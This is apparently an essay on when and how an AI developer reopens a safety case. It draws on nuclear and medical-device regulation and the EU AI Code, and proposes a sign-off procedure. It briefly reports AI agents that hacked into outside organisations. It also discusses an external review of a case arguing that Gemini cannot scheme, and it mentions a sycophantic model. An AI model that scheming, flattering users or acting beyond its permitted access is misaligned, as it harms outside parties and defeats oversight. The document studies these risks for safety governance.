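Once a developer has good evidence that a premise of its safety case has failed, it must decide whether to keep the system running, whom to tell, and who can declare the problem solved. US rules for nuclear facilities and medical devices settle these questions in advance. The nuclear rules are more detailed, but the device rules deal more directly with products that people use in unexpected ways.

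### When a nuclear safety analysis may be wrong

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites that contractors run. Each of its more hazardous nuclear facilities has a documented safety analysis, which sets out the conditions, boundaries and hazard controls that make the facility safe to operate. DOE approves this document, so it serves much the same purpose as a safety case.

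A regulation known as 10 CFR 830.203, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, covers what happens when the analysis may be inadequate. The contractor must:

1. put the facility in a safe condition, or keep it in one, until it has evaluated the situation;
2. notify DOE;
3. determine whether there is an "unreviewed safety question", and promptly report the answer;
4. submit an evaluation of the situation to DOE before lifting any restrictions it imposed under the first step.

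These duties begin with a potential inadequacy, so the contractor can't wait to prove an actual one. Under DOE's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022), the contractor needs a credible reason to believe that the analysis may be inadequate, which excludes unconfirmed rumours. The reason may come from an incident, new information or the facility itself, for example if the analysis mentions three pumps and the building has two. DOE also advises that declaring a potential inadequacy should not count as a judgement against the contractor, which removes a reason to avoid looking for one. Failing to evaluate a potential inadequacy properly might still count against the contractor.

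### Added hazards and failed premises

A situation is an unreviewed safety question if it meets any of three criteria, which correspond fairly well to the findings about the hypothetical chat assistant.

| DOE criterion | What it resembles in a safety case | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| An accident or equipment malfunction already in the analysis could be more likely, or have worse consequences | A known hazard is worse than the argument claims | 0.4% of short conversations contain a harmful reply, not 0.1% |
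| An accident or malfunction of a different type could occur | An added hazard | Families ask about suicidal relatives |
| The analysis "may not be bounding or may be otherwise inadequate" | A failed premise | The tests stopped at 20 turns |

Nuclear engineers avoid having to list every hazard by making their analysis bounding, which means that the accidents it examines are at least as bad as the ones it leaves out. One of DOE's examples compares two unlisted hazards. The general analysis of impacts usually covers a light fixture that falls on a glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material), but it may not cover a falling crane, because the impact could be worse than the analysis allowed for.

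An added hazard can make an assumption in the safety analysis wrong. For example, a new study may find that strong earthquake shaking is more likely at a site than engineers had thought. DOE requires the contractor to follow the four steps once it determines that the safety analysis may not cover the increase. If the analysis had already assumed even stronger shaking, the finding would not threaten it.

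The same rule applies to equipment failures. The contractor should declare a potential inadequacy if equipment can no longer perform its safety function and the cause lies outside the analysis's assumptions. A failure that the analysis already assumes is not a potential inadequacy.

DOE is stricter than the assistant's safety case in one respect. Where the analysis gives a figure for an accident's probability or consequences, the contractor compares new findings with that figure, because it represents the risk that DOE approved. By this standard, a rise in harmful replies from 0.1% to 0.11% might need approval even though it stays within the 0.12% limit. Where the analysis uses only broad categories, a move from "unlikely" to "anticipated" would clearly count as an increase. DOE's *Unreviewed Safety Question (USQ)* still shows an older definition with a fourth criterion, that a margin of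 safety could be reduced. DOE revised the regulation in 2020, in *Nuclear Safety Management*, and the current definition has three criteria.

The regulation looks secure for now. In May 2026, DOE's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) left it out of a rule that sets expiry dates for other regulations, partly because the financial protection system for nuclear accidents depends on it.

### Deadlines and signatures

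The regulation says "promptly" without giving a number of days. DOE's guide suggests limits:

| Stage | Suggested limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate whether the analysis may be inadequate | 7 days, or no delay if it is already clear | Contractor |
| Make the facility safe and notify DOE | Immediately | Contractor, though DOE can order more restrictions |
| Determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question | 7 days | A qualified person prepares the determination and a second one reviews it; management approves a "yes" |
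| Evaluate the safety of the situation | 30 days if the answer is yes | Contractor submits it; DOE approves it |
| Operate temporarily outside the approved analysis | 12 months | DOE |

Every contractor must write its own procedure, get DOE's approval for it and follow it, so a deadline in that procedure is binding even though the guide is not.

A contractor can put a facility in a "safe condition" without shutting it down. If engineers doubt a fire protection system, for example, the contractor might post people to watch for fires and keep operating. It can add restrictions like this without anyone's approval. Before removing them, it must submit its evaluation to DOE, and if there is an unreviewed safety question, DOE must also approve the removal. The evaluation has no suggested deadline while the facility is in a mode where the problem poses no hazard, so there is less pressure to finish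 quickly.

The determination consists of six yes-or-no questions, and a single "yes" is enough to raise an unreviewed safety question. The result determines who has the authority to approve a change, not whether the change is safe. DOE stresses that a safe change can still raise an unreviewed safety question. Similarly, an AI system can be safe while its safety case is open.

A contractor that needs to keep working while it repairs the analysis can request a "justification for continued operation". This lists the permitted work, the extra controls, the permanent repair and the event that will end the arrangement. A contractor can't use it to start a planned new activity or to get around DOE's refusal of a change. These exclusions seem important because a temporary permission could otherwise become the normal way to operate.

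If outside assessors raise many concerns at once, the contractor can agree with DOE on a schedule that puts the most serious first, unless there is an imminent hazard. It may also be reasonable to shut down until someone has sorted the concerns.

The contractor sends DOE a summary of its determinations every year, including those where the answer was no. It keeps the records through the facility's operating life and decommissioning, and hands them over to any contractor that replaces it.

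### Commercial reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, treats planned changes and discovered problems separately. The rule for planned changes is 10 CFR 50.59. As eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out, a licensee may change its plant or procedures, or run tests that its safety report does not describe, without a licence amendment unless the plan would alter the plant's technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria:

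- Four concern more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of accidents or of malfunctions that the report already evaluates.
- Two concern an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result.
- One concerns the design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
- One concerns a departure from the report's method of evaluation.

The last criterion concerns the safety analysis more than the plant itself. Engineers who replace one method of calculation with another may need an amendment even if they have not changed any equipment, unless the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. A comparable change for an AI developer would be to score its tests with a language model instead of human readers.

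Reviews of this kind are routine. *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016), by the NRC's inspector general, counted about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, close to the 52,000 new uses a year in the earlier example of a product with a billion weekly users. Screening makes this volume manageable because the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021) lets activities outside the rule's definitions go ahead without a full evaluation. A licensee that evaluates a change and decides it needs no amendment must write down why. It reports to the NRC at least every 24 months and keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

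The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would loosen the rule by letting licensees use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase is minimal. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commission hoped to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal was evidently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change finalised under the same executive order.

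Under NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), when a problem is discovered with a piece of safety equipment, an individually licensed senior reactor operator on the current shift decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the equipment can do its job. The operator must declare it either "operable" or "inoperable". If it is inoperable and the plant no longer meets a minimum condition for safe operation, NRC's *Operability Guidance* requires the plant's licensee to shut down the reactor or follow remedial actions that the plant's technical specifications already permit.

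The operator starts by presuming that the equipment works. A question or concern, even from an NRC inspector, is not enough to end this presumption. Suppose the bearings of an emergency generator run hot during a test and the operator still considers it operable. An inspector who disagrees should bring credible technical evidence, such as a rising temperature trend that the operator overlooked or a lower temperature limit in the manufacturer's manual. If the evidence shows a substantial effect on the generator's function, the presumption no longer holds, and the operator has to provide a further basis for relying on the generator.

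This presumption is almost the reverse of the rule in Assurance 2.0, where an uninvestigated doubt immediately leaves a claim unsupported. It is reasonable for a generator because staff regularly test whether that same generator can do its job. The chat assistant's developer has no comparable tests of long conversations.

### Medical devices and intended use

Reactor operators usually plan any new way of using the reactor. Medical device makers have less control, because US doctors may lawfully use a device for purposes its maker never proposed (off-label use).

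Makers of many moderate-risk medical devices enter the US market by submitting a 510(k), which must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81, the maker must submit a new 510(k) before introducing a major change in the intended use, or a change to the device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A device with a truly new intended use cannot be substantially equivalent to the existing device, so the maker needs another route, such as premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

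Under 21 CFR 801.4, a device's intended use is the objective intent of those responsible for its labelling, which the FDA can infer from their claims, the device's design or the way they distribute it. The regulation used to require a maker that knew of another use to provide adequate labelling for it. In 2021 the FDA removed that requirement and added that it would not infer a new intended use solely from a maker's knowledge that health care providers were using an authorised device for that use.

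By analogy, the assistant's developer would not need a new submission just because it found in its logs that families were asking about suicidal relatives, but it might need one if it advertised the assistant as a way to check on a relative.

A maker still has other duties based on what it knows. Under 21 CFR Part 803, it must report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, including through user error. The limit is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Off-label use can therefore lead to reports and to entries in a risk file like the one ISO 14971 describes. Neither obliges the maker to argue that the use is safe, so a use could become common with the maker's full knowledge before anyone had to make that argument.

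### How the FDA reopened the case of surgical mesh

Surgeons have used synthetic mesh to repair hernias since the 1950s. In the 1970s, gynaecologists began using hernia mesh to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop out of place. By the 1990s, some were cutting it to shape and inserting it through the vagina. Manufacturers then made mesh for this purpose, and in 2002 the FDA cleared the first product specifically for prolapse through a 510(k). An off-label use had become an intended use, supported largely by equivalence to earlier mesh.

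| Date | What the FDA found or did |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | Warned of complications after more than 1,000 reports in three years about mesh for prolapse and incontinence, but called them rare |
| July 2011 | Had received 1,503 more reports about prolapse repair alone from 2008 to 2010; concluded that serious complications of vaginal repair were "not rare" and that mesh might work no better than surgery without it |
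| January 2012 | Began ordering manufacturers to study their products' safety and effectiveness |
| January 2016 | Moved mesh for vaginal prolapse repair into the highest risk class and required applications for premarket approval by July 2018 |
| April 2019 | Ordered the last two manufacturers to stop selling it, because they had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

In safety-case terms, the defeater was undercutting. Evidence that mesh worked well in the abdominal wall could be sound without supporting the inference that it would work well in a different operation on different tissue. The reports could not show how often complications occurred, but they were enough for the FDA to demand better evidence.

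The change in 2016 seems to have been decisive because it moved the burden of proof. Until then, the products could stay on sale while the FDA gathered evidence of harm. Afterwards, the manufacturers had to show that the benefits justified the risks, which they failed to do. But ten and a half years passed between the first warning and the final order, and surgeons could keep implanting the remaining products throughout. The order also did nothing for women who already had the mesh. A developer that has let people download its model would face a similar problem.

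### Five common parts

These procedures differ greatly in speed and strictness, but each has a trigger, an interim state, a requirement for evidence, someone with authority to decide, and a record.

| Part | DOE facility | Reactor equipment | Surgical mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible reason to think the analysis may be inadequate | A condition with a substantial effect on a safety function | Accumulating reports of injury |
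| Interim state | Restrictions that the contractor imposes at once | In service if operable; otherwise shutdown or permitted remedies | On sale, with warnings |
| Evidence | Six questions, then an evaluation of the situation | Tests, analysis, experience or engineering judgement | Manufacturers' studies, then applications for approval |
| Authority | Contractor to restrict; DOE to lift restrictions if there is an unreviewed safety question | Senior reactor operator, subject to NRC inspection | FDA |
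| Record | Kept for the life of the facility | Licensee's documentation, which inspectors sample | Public warnings and orders |

Under NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments*, in force since January 2026, inspectors review a modest sample of 15 to 21 determinations a year at a site with one reactor, which takes about 100 hours.

Of the five parts, the interim state is probably where the DOE procedure and the mesh case differ most. DOE's contractor has to make the facility safe before anyone knows how serious the problem is, whereas the FDA let mesh sales continue while it assessed the problem.

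### How far the comparison holds for AI

A nuclear site has few users, and its operator decides what they do. DOE's contractors must review any experiment that the safety analysis does not describe before anyone runs it, and DOE interprets "experiment" broadly enough to include new activities. An AI developer could apply this rule to its own plans, such as connecting the assistant to new tools. It can't review the public's new uses in advance, because it usually learns of them only after people have started. For unforeseen uses, DOE's procedure for potential inadequacies in the safety analysis is therefore the closer model, and 10 CFR 50.59 is of little help.

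With more users, more harm can also occur before the same deadline. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day with distressed users, 0.5% of them are long, and 10% of the long ones contain a seriously harmful reply. That is five harmful conversations a day. If the developer took the full seven days to investigate, seven more for a determination and 30 for an evaluation, and restricted nothing until the end, there would be about 220. If it limited the length of conversations after the first seven days, and the limit worked, there would be about 35. DOE lets contractors impose temporary controls during the initial investigation too, and a developer with this many users would have more reason to do so.

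Nuclear engineers also have a fixed design to compare their findings with. The analysis specifies the number of pumps, the expected temperatures and the time operators have to respond, so engineers can check whether it covers a finding. Few people could say as precisely what a general-purpose assistant is for. Its developer could at least write down the tested conversation lengths, types of user and failure rates, and treat anything outside them as a potential inadequacy. Bounding would still be difficult. Engineers can calculate that a falling crane hits harder than a light fixture, but nobody has a comparable scale for conversations, so a developer cannot simply test the worst one and assume that the rest are safer.

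Medical devices are closer to AI on both points, since they can have millions of users and doctors find new purposes for them. But a trained professional usually chooses the off-label use and can watch for harm. A family that pastes a relative's messages into a chat assistant has no such professional.

A more serious difference is that AI developers have no licensing authority over them. DOE and the FDA can refuse to let a product or facility return to normal, and the NRC can withhold a licence amendment. An AI developer that copied the procedure on its own would declare the problem, evaluate it and lift its own restrictions. Parts of the nuclear system also rely on self-assessment. Contractors make the first determination themselves, and a reactor operator doesn't call the NRC before declaring a generator operable. But those people work within procedures or licences that a government agency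 has approved, and they know that an inspector may later ask for their reasons. DOE is not fully independent either, because it owns the facilities and wants the work done, but its approval still comes from outside the company that made the mistake.

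## What reopening an AI safety case requires, and who signs

No government agency licenses frontier AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. European Union law does require developers of the most advanced models to manage the largest risks, and a code of practice describes when they should revisit their reasoning. Beyond that, developers mostly follow procedures they wrote themselves.

### When the European Code calls for an update

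The legal duties come from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains, in its safety and security chapter, how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. A company that signs agrees to give a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases a model.

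A Model Report contains much of what a safety case would. The developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks, meaning very large-scale dangers, are acceptable, and describe the safety margins. The developer must also say how it expects people to use the model and explain its assumptions about that use. Finally, it must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, so it must name some defeaters of its own argument before release.

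After release, the developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification is "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds. The right-hand column gives a possible instance of each for the hypothetical chat assistant.

| Example in the Code | Chat assistant |
|---|---|
| One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred | More than 1% of conversations run past 20 turns, a limit that the developer had written down |
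| The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed or will change materially | The developer lets the assistant remember earlier conversations |
| The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially | A rival service closes and its users bring their long conversations to the assistant |
| The model or a similar one has had a serious incident or near miss | Another company's assistant encourages a user to self-harm at turn 200 |
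| Developments cast material doubt on the tests or the risk assessment | Researchers show that 20-turn tests do not predict behaviour in longer conversations |

The main weakness of indicators set in advance is that the developer can list only conditions it foresaw. The update provision avoids this because a material change in use counts whether or not anyone foresaw it. The provision requires only "reasonable grounds", which is well short of proof, so a developer shouldn't wait until it has sustained a defeater. Because of the word "materially", it need not update the report when it finds students writing about their exams. But the provision gives no figure for how much change is material, and the developer is the first to judge.

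The Code covers only systemic risks, so it is narrower than the assistant's safety case. A developer could argue that wrong answers to a few hundred families are a serious risk but not a systemic one, and that the Code therefore requires no update.

When the report must be updated, the developer has to repeat the full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It can keep any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so it would not have to repeat its chemical weapons tests because of a discovery about long conversations. The updated report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office can read some of the evidence itself. A changelog must explain what the developer changed and why.

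### Deadlines that start late

Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. Together with the rules on updates, they give this timetable:

| Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deliberately changes the model | Finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change | AI Office, within five business days of confirming the update |
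| Something else undermines the justification | "A reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware of it | AI Office, within five business days of confirming the update |
| The model is among the developer's most capable | At least every six months, with exceptions | AI Office |
| A serious incident occurs | 2 to 15 days depending on severity, then every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

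The five-business-day limit starts only when the developer confirms the update. A developer that discovers a new use in January and debates it until May still has five business days in May. Whether it broke the rules depends on whether four months was a reasonable time to take.

The six-month rule also has a gap. A developer can skip the periodic update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. This exception has no condition about changes in use. So if people start using an unchanged model in a dangerous new way, the AI Office may hear about it only if the developer concludes that its justification has failed, if a serious incident occurs, or if the Office asks.

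The update provision also doesn't require interim safeguards while the developer reassesses the risk. Under the Code's general process, the developer must add safeguards once it determines that a risk is unacceptable, whereas a DOE contractor must make a facility safe as soon as it has a credible reason to doubt the analysis. Companies that sign the Code do recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a useful feature the Code shares with DOE's guide.

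To find new uses, developers must monitor their models after release. The European Commission suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and watching public forums for patterns of use. Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, usually including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days.

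### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to comply with these parts of the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, most relevant developers have signed the Code, and the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. If those are not enough, the Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can also demand a developer's model reports and fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer.

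The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

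*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The incidents also involved the behaviour of the companies' own agents, so they do not show how the Office would respond to a developer that learned public use of its model had changed but did not update its Model Report.

### The rules developers write for themselves

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and some internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May as an explanation of how the company's practices align with the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company's older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations,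 and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Other developers also leave these decisions to their own governance bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind sends its response plans to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors.

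The most detailed rules for reopening a safety case are in the guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026, which require safety documentation before a company starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, the process has several checks:

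- Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond to it.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- The senior leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews.
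- The company's oversight committee can see the safety case, and auditors have enough access to check it.
- If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company activates a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The plan to pause is close to DOE's rule, because a problem that *could* invalidate the case is enough to trigger a pause. Under a separate rule, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI also commits to publishing what it finds when it investigates a serious incident, along with the changes it makes.

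The guidelines cover training, not public use. Pausing a training run delays a company's work and costs it money, but it doesn't cut users off mid-conversation. To apply the same rule to a chat assistant, a developer would need a less drastic option than switching it off, such as a limit on conversation length that engineers had already built and tested. The developer would also need a different source of warnings, because it can watch its own training runs closely but learns about public use from partial logs, complaints and lawsuits.

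Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining how its models' capabilities, the possible threats and its safeguards relate to one another. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model affects the analysis. The families' questions about suicidal relatives would not trigger this early update, because the assistant itself would not have changed. Under a rule like this, the questions could wait months for the next report unless the developer chose to act sooner.

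A schedule still has an advantage over triggers, because it makes the developer review the safety case even when nothing has triggered a review. Scheduled reviews catch gradual changes that nobody thought important enough to report. The two work better together, because triggers catch dangers that cannot wait for the next scheduled review.

### Four person-months with one safety case

Six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, to test what independent scrutiny can add. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the review took about four person-months, with each reviewer working roughly one day a week for three months. The reviewers had little contact with the company and worked mainly from its published paper.

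The reviewers wanted the safety case to state and justify how long it remains valid. The closest thing they describe is DeepMind's assumption, in the model card, that if a model stays below an alert threshold, no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the corresponding dangerous capability. The reviewers were concerned because the argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, and the company is actively trying to improve some of them. For example, an assistant is more useful if it understands its own situation. The reviewers therefore asked for a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would make the safety case invalid.

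This request goes further than a list of triggers, such as a rule that the case fails if the model passes a certain test. A sub-argument would also need an explanation of why the developer would see such behaviour in time and why its absence is reassuring. Others could then challenge that explanation like any other part of the case.

The review also shows why it is hard to reopen a case whose scope is vague. DeepMind's paper applies to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. If a new team started using the model for a new purpose, nobody could tell from the published paper whether the case covered it. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, which would leave no approval to withdraw.

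DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters but said that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that the company regarded these as acceptable residual risks, but it had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable, so a later investigator would have nothing to compare new evidence with. A developer that accepts a risk expecting it to affect ten people a year knows that it has to reconsider if it finds 30, but a developer that has only called the risk acceptable might not.

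The reviewers, a team of part-time outsiders without access to DeepMind's systems, found a new objection in public records. DeepMind had claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and argued from this that a misaligned AI would need exceptional stealth to cause it. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth. The examples challenge DeepMind's premise, though they do not show that Gemini is dangerous.

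### A procedure assembled from these parts

The procedure below combines the European, nuclear and company rules with the review of DeepMind's case. No developer or regulator has adopted it as a whole, and nobody has tested it. The time limits are suggestions, loosely based on DOE's.

| Step | What to do | Time limit | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Write down the pattern, the part of the argument it concerns and what would refute the doubt | Same day | Anyone can file it; a named person takes charge |
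| 2. Restrict | Limit the affected use and set a deadline for the investigation | One day if the possible harm is severe | Safety officer on call |
| 3. Investigate | Establish whether the pattern is real and whether it breaks the argument | 7 days for a first answer, 30 for a full one | Staff outside the product team |
| 4. Revise or accept | Change the system, the claim or the evidence, or accept a residual risk and give reasons | Within the same 30 days | Risk owner |
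| 5. Re-examine | Check every other claim and product that relied on the failed premise | Within the same 30 days | Safety case team |
| 6. Challenge | Try to show that the revised case is wrong | 14 days | Internal dissenter and outside reviewer |
| 7. Sign | Approve the revised case, its scope and its next review date | 5 days | Signatories inside and outside the company |
| 8. Publish | Send the case to the regulator and a summary to the public | 5 business days for the regulator, 30 days for the public | Developer |

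Most findings would end at the first step. If a quick check shows that the argument still supports its top claim, the developer records the reason and deals with any new hazard separately. The record could be a defeater card, as long as it includes what should prompt someone to revisit the question. Even a team that observes 1,000 new uses a week could then reserve the full procedure for perhaps one of them.

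For the long conversations, the developer would act within a day to limit chats with distressed users to 20 turns. At the earlier rate of five harmful conversations a day, about five people would receive a seriously harmful reply before the limit took effect.

Because only one long conversation in ten is harmful in this example, the restriction also cuts short nine others for every harmful one it prevents, and some of those nine may have been helping the user. If all the steps up to signing took the full 49 days, the developer would prevent about 245 harmful conversations and interrupt about 2,200 others. It should therefore offer those users another source of help and finish the steps as soon as it can. If the developer misses the deadline, it should keep the restriction in place, or tighten it if it is not working, so that the developer gains nothing by delay.

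A restriction can also prevent the developer from collecting evidence it needs. With a 20-turn limit, for example, there are no new long conversations to study. Before imposing the limit, the developer should save the logs it is allowed to keep. It can then read 73 old conversations, if that many are independent and representative, or test the assistant with volunteers who are not in distress. It shouldn't lift the limit for real users in a crisis just to collect data.

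If the doubt remains after the investigation, the developer can retrain the assistant and test it again, narrow the claim to conversations of up to 20 turns and enforce that limit permanently, or accept the remaining risk. If it accepts the risk, it should record the expected number of people harmed, its reasons for tolerating that number and the date the acceptance expires.

It is easy to neglect re-examining dependent claims once the immediate problem seems solved. The 20-turn tests may also support the claims about medical advice and violence, and the developer may have relied on those tests for a voice product or a version for schools. The failure may also cast doubt on any claim about how quickly the developer finds new uses.

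When challenging the case, the outside reviewer should see the evidence before reading the developer's conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this for residual risks and for judging which parts of a case are weakest, so that the developer's view does not bias the reviewer's. The internal dissenter works for the developer and so may know which test its team skipped.

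In the published summary, the developer should say which premise failed, when it learned of the failure, what it changed and who approved the change. It can leave out users' messages and instructions for getting around a safeguard. The reviewers of DeepMind's case think a developer that withholds evidence should say that more evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. Trusted reviewers could then examine that evidence under controlled access.

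### Who should sign

Having company staff sign has two advantages. They know the system, the logs and the earlier tests, which an outsider might need weeks to learn. They can also act at once. If a developer had to wait two days for an outside body to authorise the limit on conversation length, ten more people would receive a harmful reply.

However, the company earns money from the product that its staff would have to restrict. OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model in April 2025, despite its testers' misgivings, shows that a company can make the wrong decision even when it asks for expert opinions. This can happen without bad faith, because the people who decide may find the reassuring evidence more convincing.

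Vetoes inside the company help more when the people who hold them think independently. Suppose each of three senior leaders would notice and object to a fatal flaw half the time. If their judgements are independent, the flaw gets past all of them one time in eight. If they all rely on the same briefing and miss the same flaws, it gets past them half the time, and the second and third vetoes add nothing. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines should make the vetoes more useful because it gives the leaders a second account of the risk.

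A veto is also less useful if its holder can't safely use it. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, one of them a co-lead of its safety cases programme, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they acted within the company's norms and that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The letter gives only their side, but whatever the reasons for the dismissals, an employee who depends on a company for a salary is less able to refuse to sign than someone who doesn't.

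The board is one alternative. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, says the board's Safety and Security Committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. A board has more authority than a safety team and is further from daily sales targets. But it meets infrequently, depends on staff for information and has a duty to the company's future. The EU Code reduces some of these problems by dividing the work. The executive who supports and monitors risk management cannot also run research or product development, and someone else provides assurance to the board. Neither this provision nor the one on updates specifies who must approve a revised Model Report.

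A regulator would be more independent. Under the Code, the AI Office receives Model Reports but does not approve them, so a developer can publish an update and carry on unless the Office intervenes. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before he resigned, has argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). If that included approval by a regulator, as at DOE's facilities, the regulator would need many more qualified people, and approval could become the slowest step in every repair.

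The review of DeepMind's case gives a rough idea of how many reviewers would be needed. If a developer reopened its safety case once a week and each outside review took four person-months, it would need about 17 full-time reviewers. If the reviewers could examine only the changed part of the argument and finish in a quarter of the time, four or five would be enough. That seems manageable for a large company, but a single regulator would need that many for every developer it supervised.

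Embedded assessors, outsiders who work within the company and see much of what its employees see, could combine independence with inside knowledge. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They urged the company to keep that promise and not to use their dismissals as a reason to withdraw it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes embedded evaluators with similar access among his proposed principles for legislation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports from outside.

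An embedded assessor who can read every log may still lack the authority to stop anything, and can then only report what they find. Assessors may also grow close to the people they work with, or soften their findings to keep a contract. To reduce these risks, a regulator or an industry fund could pay them, and they could move to another company every few years, though they would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful.

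The best arrangement is probably to make restrictions easy to impose and hard to lift. Speed matters most when people may be in danger, and the conflict of interest matters most when the company wants to return to normal. Different people can therefore sign at each point:

| Decision | Who signs |
|---|---|
| Impose or tighten a restriction | One safety officer, at any hour |
| Close a doubt that leaves the argument intact | A safety case engineer, with outside assessors checking a sample |
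| Accept a residual risk | The executive who owns the risk and the head of safety |
| Lift a restriction after a premise has failed | The same two people and an embedded outside assessor |
| Lift a restriction where the possible harm is catastrophic | All of these, the board committee and a regulator |

The executive's signature matters even though it is the least independent. Someone who can change the product and spend the money has to be responsible for the risk, or the safety team will be left with a problem it cannot fix. The outside assessor should sign a narrower statement that the evidence supports the revised claim, within the stated scope and until the stated date.

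An outside assessor might be too cautious, and for an ordinary product that could deprive people of something useful for months. The assessor should therefore have a deadline and give reasons for refusing. Unless the possible harm is catastrophic, the board could overrule a refusal after publishing both the assessor's reasons and its own. For catastrophic harms, the restriction should stay until the regulator agrees to lift it. No regulator has this role for frontier AI, so a developer adopting this arrangement today would have to leave the regulator's signature blank or find an independent body willing to sign instead.
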